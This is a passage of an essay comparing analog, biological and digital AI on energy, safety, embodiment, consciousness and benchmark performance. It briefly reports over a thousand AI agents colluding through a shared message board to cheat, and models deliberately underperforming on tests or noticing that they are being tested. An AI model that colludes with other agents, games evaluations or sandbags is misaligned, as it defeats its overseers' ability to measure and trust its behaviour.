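Averaging is harder to keep than copying. In the earlier example, averaging two copies' gradients lowered a weight from 1.0 to 0.97. If an analog component can hold only multiples of 0.1, the new value rounds back to 1.0 and the update is lost. Engineers can store precise weights in digital memory and update the analog components only when the accumulated changes are large enough to register, but this brings back some of the overhead of digital hardware.

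Learning separately could also cancel the energy savings. Suppose an analog device can learn a skill with a thousandth of the energy that digital training takes. A thousand devices that each learn the skill alone will use as much energy as one digital training run, and a million will use a thousand times as much. The devices may still save energy overall if people use each one heavily for years. But a developer who trains one digital model and loads it into a million calibrated chips uses energy for training only once and saves energy during use.

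### Would analog AI be safer?

Hinton has suggested that analog AI would be safer because separate systems could not pool their weights. Analog hardware would remove some dangers, since a thief could not copy a system by stealing a file, and a developer could not make 100,000 copies of a capable system overnight. Each new system would take time and energy to teach, which would give people longer to notice problems.

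But systems can work together without pooling weights. The 1,200 OpenAI agents that helped one another cheat in July 2026 used a shared message board, and analog systems that could read and write could use one too. They could also teach one another by distillation, though more slowly.

Analog hardware would also make safety testing harder. Each analog system that had learned separately would need its own tests, whereas tests of one digital copy apply to every copy with the same weights. Researchers could not save an exact copy of an analog system before an accident and study it afterwards, or fix a fault once and send the correction to every system.

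Any protection would also depend on developers choosing hardware that can't share weights, but calibrated chips offer low power while still allowing weights to be copied. If analog systems did run on 30 watts, governments would find them harder to detect than data centres, which need large buildings and a lot of electricity.

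## Whether a living body or analog physics is needed

Some critics reject the whole comparison because they hold that brains do something no digital network can, and that easy copying and fast training cannot make up for it. Much of their case concerns consciousness rather than ability. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, defines intelligence as what a system can do, and calls a system conscious if it feels like something to be that system. On these definitions, a machine could do everything a person can without being conscious.

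### Continuous physics and finite digits

A neuron's voltage can take any value within its range, while a digital chip stores numbers with a limited number of digits. In October 2026, the commentator Jim Stewartson wrote that no digital computer will ever be truly intelligent, because converting information to bits loses "the infinite resolution of reality". He was replying to Hinton's view that a digital computer can simulate any theory of how the brain works, unless the theory involves quantum effects.

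Seth makes the more careful claim that digital computers can simulate continuous processes, but usually not exactly, and that in some systems a tiny error grows until the simulation no longer matches the original process. He also lists brain processes that digital models tend to leave out, such as electric fields and chemicals that spread freely between cells. One of these chemicals, nitric oxide, passes through cell membranes, so an artificial neuron would have to detect it at an enormous number of points.

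The usual reply is that noise limits how much a continuous signal can carry. If a signal typically varies by S and the noise by N, each reading of it can provide at most about

½ log₂(1 + S²/N²) bits.

Suppose a neuron's voltage varies by 10 millivolts and the noise by 0.1 millivolts. Each reading then carries about 6.6 bits, and cutting the noise to a tenth would add only 3.3 more. If the voltage contains no ripples faster than 1,000 a second, 2,000 readings a second capture all of it. The total is about 13,000 bits a second, which is a lot for one neuron but finite.

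Real neurons have limited precision. In 1995 Zachary Mainen and Terrence Sejnowski repeatedly injected the same current into neurons from a rat's cortex. When the current fluctuated, as natural input does, the spike times matched across trials to within about a millisecond. When it was constant, they drifted apart from one trial to the next. A computer can easily record times to the millisecond or far more finely.

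Noise also weakens the point about growing errors. Suppose any difference doubles every 10 milliseconds. A rounding error of one part in 65,536, which is what 16 bits allow, would take 160 milliseconds to grow to full size. Noise of 1% in the brain would take only about 66 milliseconds. The simulation would soon differ from the brain, but a second run of the same brain would differ from the first even sooner. A machine can match a brain's abilities without producing the same thoughts.

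This reply leaves two problems. A process that a simulation leaves out could matter even if it is noisy, and simulating 86 billion neurons at 13,000 bits a second each would take a great deal of computing power. But these are obstacles to imitating a brain, and a machine may be able to do the same job in another way.

Seth gives the example of Adrian Thompson, who used a form of simulated evolution to configure programmable chips. Some of the circuits worked only because of where their parts lay in relation to the chip's power supply. Others depended on the temperature of the room, a problem Thompson tried to overcome by evolving circuits in fridges set to different temperatures. These circuits used physics that a programmer would ignore, yet one of their best-known tasks was to tell a high tone from a low one, which a simple program can do on any computer.

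A similar question is whether timing matters. Seth, in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, points out that only the order of steps matters to an algorithm, so it would be the same algorithm with a million years between steps. Brains have to keep up with the world, but a digital system can too if it runs fast enough. In 2023, researchers at the University of Zurich reported that a drone controlled by a digital network had won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. It had practised in a simulator for the equivalent of 23 days, which took less than an hour. The course was known in advance, so the result is evidence of fast control, not of coping with unfamiliar places.

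### A body that has to stay alive

In *Mortal Computation*, Ororbia and Friston (2023) argue that intelligent behaviour is closely connected to staying alive in surroundings that could end one's existence. They think it "may be necessary" to consider mortal computation, Hinton's term for computation tied to its hardware, for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human abilities. They do not insist that engineers abandon ordinary computing entirely.

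They also argue from the energy that digital computers spend moving data to and from memory. They cite Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum amount of heat for erasing one bit, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Reading a bit from an AI chip's main memory takes over a billion times as much energy. However, the minimum is the same for every kind of hardware, so digital chips also have plenty of room to improve. High energy use makes a skill expensive to run on a digital computer, not impossible.

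Their argument from embodiment is more relevant. When people think about an action or an object, they partly reactivate the brain systems they use for moving and perceiving. Ororbia and Friston add that a creature with a body helps produce the information it learns from, because what it does affects what it sees next.

A 1963 experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein supports this. They put pairs of kittens in a kind of carousel. One kitten walked, and its movements carried the other in a basket, so both saw much the same things. The walking kittens learned to stretch out their paws as they approached a surface and to avoid an apparent drop. The carried kittens did not, although they caught up after a few days of moving freely. Acting therefore helps an animal learn to guide its movements by sight, but the experiment did not test anything like reasoning.

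Reasoning seems to need much less movement. Children with spinal muscular atrophy have very weak muscles, and some never walk, but on average they score as well as other children on intelligence tests. But they see, hear and touch things, and people respond to them, so their development doesn't show that a mind could learn without any contact with the world.

The need to stay alive is the least tested part of the theory. It may explain why animals have goals. A language model gets its goals from training and from the people who use it, and can pursue them without an interest in its own survival. A system that had to look after itself for years, with nobody repairing its hardware or choosing its tasks, might need something closer to what Ororbia and Friston describe.

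Seth also thinks life matters, but his claim is about consciousness. His view, biological naturalism, is that only living things can be conscious, though perhaps not all of them are. He starts from the theory that brains perceive by predicting their sensory input. A brain's most basic function is to keep its body alive, so it also predicts and regulates things such as heart rate and blood oxygen. In Seth's account, emotions are how this regulation feels from the inside, and the regulation extends to the chemistry of every cell. He admits that he has no decisive argument for the view and that most researchers don't share it.

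This does not imply that a lifeless system must be bad at its tasks, and Seth grants that today's AI systems are arguably already intelligent in some ways. He also allows that consciousness might be useful or even necessary for some forms of intelligence. If it is necessary, there should be tasks that a machine without consciousness always fails, but nobody has identified one.

### Memory, processing and learning in one place

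In a brain, synapses are involved in memory, processing and learning, while a digital computer keeps these functions separate. It is also hard to separate hardware from software in a brain. Seth cites work by Chaitanya Chintaluri and Tim Vogels suggesting that some neurons fire partly to clear harmful by-products of their own metabolism, so the same spike would both signal other neurons and help maintain the cell.

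This makes it harder to describe the brain as a computer running a program. Piccinini (2025), in *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought*, argues that the evidence about neurons rules out one famous theory of this kind, in which thinking means processing sentence-like symbols as a digital computer would. He concludes that neurons compute, but not digitally. Even if he is right about brains, that doesn't limit what a digital machine can do. The networks behind chatbots don't reason by applying fixed rules to sentence-like symbols either.

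The same goes for the steam engine governor, an older example that Seth uses. As the engine speeds up, two heavy balls swing outwards and close a valve, which slows the engine down. Nothing in the device calculates a speed, so it would be a mistake to call it a computer. But modern engines have digital controllers that do the job well by measuring the speed and calculating a correction.

Some differences in design do affect ability. Subutai Ahmad told Burger and colleagues that all the columns of the cortex work at once, while the layers of a language model run one after another. Piccinini considers the general argument that brains are parallel and computers serial a weak one, because a chip's circuits also perform many operations at once. Waiting for the previous layer slows the network but doesn't change what it can compute.

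Learning during use matters more. Burger recalls an example from a book by Jeff Hawkins, the founder of Numenta, in which someone raises a basement step that has always been a few inches too low. The next time they go down, they forget and nearly fall, but by the third or fourth time their legs have adjusted. A chatbot could handle a changed fact by keeping a note of it, but a note that the step is higher would help much less to time leg movements. Frozen weights are therefore a bigger handicap for movement than for conversation.

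### The brain as one design among several

The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* argues the opposite. It says AI borrowed many early ideas from neuroscience, such as storing knowledge in connection strengths, but much of its recent success came from moving away from the brain.

Around 2015, the most promising networks for language were recurrent ones, which carry their activity forward from one moment to the next as brains do. In 2017 the transformer replaced recurrence with attention, a mechanism that compares the tokens in a text with one another by multiplying one set of unit activities by another. This would be awkward to do with neurons, which are suited to multiplying activities by connection strengths. A transformer marks each token with its position in the text but does not track time, so it cannot by itself wait ten seconds before answering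 a question.

Digital hardware made this design practical because it can carry out almost any mathematical operation. So comparing the abilities unique to brains or to machines doesn't always favour the brain. In Burger's podcast, Nicolò Fusi of Microsoft Research suggests that recurrent networks could also have learned language well enough, and that transformers won largely because they let information flow freely and used the available chips efficiently. If he is right, several quite different designs can lead to similar abilities.

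Transformers learned from text and pictures that people made, and their strengths are mostly in tasks that people can express in those forms. The success of this one unusual design doesn't prove that it can reach every human ability.

### The dispute about consciousness

Kantrowitz reported that in June 2026 Hinton said of current AI systems, "I believe they're already conscious". His main evidence was that models sometimes deliberately underperform in tests or ask whether someone is testing them. Researchers then write that the model was "aware" of the test, and Hinton argued that in everyday language, being aware means being conscious. His critics reply that a system can detect a test without experiencing anything, as a smoke alarm detects smoke.

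Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, had already rejected a similar claim by the biologist Richard Dawkins, who was impressed by his conversations with Claude. Marcus argues in *Richard Dawkins and The Claude Delusion* that Claude's remarks about its inner life imitate what people write rather than report anything it feels. He adds that a chess computer is intelligent by some definitions without being conscious. Part of his argument is that a language model "effectively memorizes the entire internet", which overstates what the weights can hold. His main point doesn't depend on that claim, because a model could find general patterns in people's descriptions of feelings and still feel nothing.

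Kleiner tries to show that even people who regard consciousness as a computation should doubt that today's AI is conscious. The argument goes as follows:

1. If pain is a computation, every creature that feels pain performs that computation.
2. Some animal feels pain but cannot run computer programs.
3. Any system that performs a program's computation must also be able to perform the basic operations the program consists of, and could therefore run programs.
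4. So the computation in pain cannot be a program, and must be a mortal computation.

The argument depends mostly on its third step. The same reasoning applied to skills would imply that face recognition cannot be a program, because paper wasps recognise one another's faces and nobody can program a wasp, yet phones recognise faces. The obvious reply is that wasps and phones get similar results through different computations. Kleiner accepts this kind of distinction and makes a claim only about what the computation is, not about which results a machine can produce. Kleiner also leaves open whether an ordinary computer could realise a mortal computation.

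Experts remain divided on whether AI will become conscious. In a 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers, cited in *AI and Consciousness*, 25% expected conscious AI within ten years and 70% expected it by 2100. Seth, Block and Tononi (2026) argue in *Three reasons why AI is not conscious and perhaps never will be* that intelligence alone is not enough for experience.

None of this settles which system learns or reasons better, because the same performance is compatible with either answer. The Transmitter asks whether a supposedly conscious network, slowed to one step a year, would be stuck in one feeling for all that time. That is a hard question about experience, but a proof the network wrote at that speed would be just as valid. Seth makes a related point with a simulated rainstorm, which gets nothing wet, although simulated arithmetic does give real answers.

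### Mathematics, physics and experiments

Results from late 2026 are a better test of the claims about ability. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed and one of the most famous problems in mathematics. The proof was written in Lean, and Lean's community confirmed it the following day. Alpöge had worked on it with Claude, which contributed much of the solution despite having no living body and running on digital chips.

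Claude had a lot of help. Alpöge, an expert, guided the approach for much of the work, though he said that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Lean could reject any faulty step, and Claude had learned from mathematics that people had written. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents had similar help. These results therefore don't show that a machine can do mathematics without people, but they are very hard to reconcile with the claim that digital systems only recombine what people have already produced.

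*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) used 50 unpublished calculations from theoretical physics to reduce the chance that a model could find the answers in its training data. Most of them would take a leading expert up to a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right, at an average cost of less than $3 per problem. Some of its answers looked wrong at first because the human solutions contained mistakes. With only 50 problems, its true success rate on such questions could be as low as about 89%. People had also turned each problem into a well-defined question, which can be a large part of research.

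Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested some of that work in *TasteVal*. On eight open-ended problems in AI research, Claude Opus 5.5 decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while a separate coding agent ran them. Compared with the best attempt on each problem by any of 24 experts, Claude used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently.

Like the walking kittens, a model that chooses an experiment and sees the outcome determines what it learns next by its own actions. It can do this through software, without muscles or a metabolism. But the experiments in TasteVal were computer programs, which run quickly and give clear results. TasteVal didn't test slower and messier research, such as research that involves growing cells or interviewing patients.

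### Robots

Critics who stress the body have better evidence in robotics. In the 1980s, Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults on intelligence tests more easily than they could match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. The gap has since narrowed. In November 2025, the company Physical Intelligence reported that its robots had made espresso drinks for 13 hours and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours. The robots had learned from human demonstrations, their own practice, and corrections by people who took over when the robots made mistakes.

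Longer and more varied chores were still difficult. The 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge set 50 household tasks in a realistic simulation and provided 10,000 human demonstrations, about 200 per task. The winning system scored 26%, even with partial credit for unfinished tasks. These results are a year old, so they may underestimate what robots can do at the end of 2026.

It is unclear whether the robots struggle because they lack a living body. They already have bodies, and they act and see what happens. A robot arm can do many jobs under a person's remote control that it can't do by itself, so the main problem in those jobs is control rather than hardware. This could be because brains have a special way of learning to move or, more simply, because nobody has collected movement data on the scale of the internet's text. Limited touch may also contribute. A human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors,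 far more than most robot hands, so the robot lacks some of the information a person uses.

A fair test would give robots a much better sense of touch and far more practice. If they were still clumsy, the case that living brains have some special property would be stronger.

### Judging research proposals

Models have also done badly at a task that involves no movement. Baig, Joren and Benton collected 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals for *TASTE* (2026) and asked models which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with the experts' choice 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. When Sarah Wang reran the test that November, newer models did no better than guessing, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance.

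Guessing on 92 pairs gives 50% on average, and scores between about 40% and 60% are common, so even the best result is only weak evidence of skill. The experts' choices are also an imperfect standard, since by the same estimate people would disagree with them on nearly a quarter of the pairs.

The contrast with TasteVal suggests that scarce feedback, rather than the lack of a body or analog physics, could explain the result in *TASTE*. Claude could run an experiment and correct itself in TasteVal, whereas the models in *TASTE* had to predict how experts would judge work that nobody had yet done. Training for that kind of judgement is difficult because it can take years to find out which proposal was better, and the rejected one is often never tried. People have the same problem, but experienced researchers have watched many projects succeed or fail, including failures that nobody wrote up.
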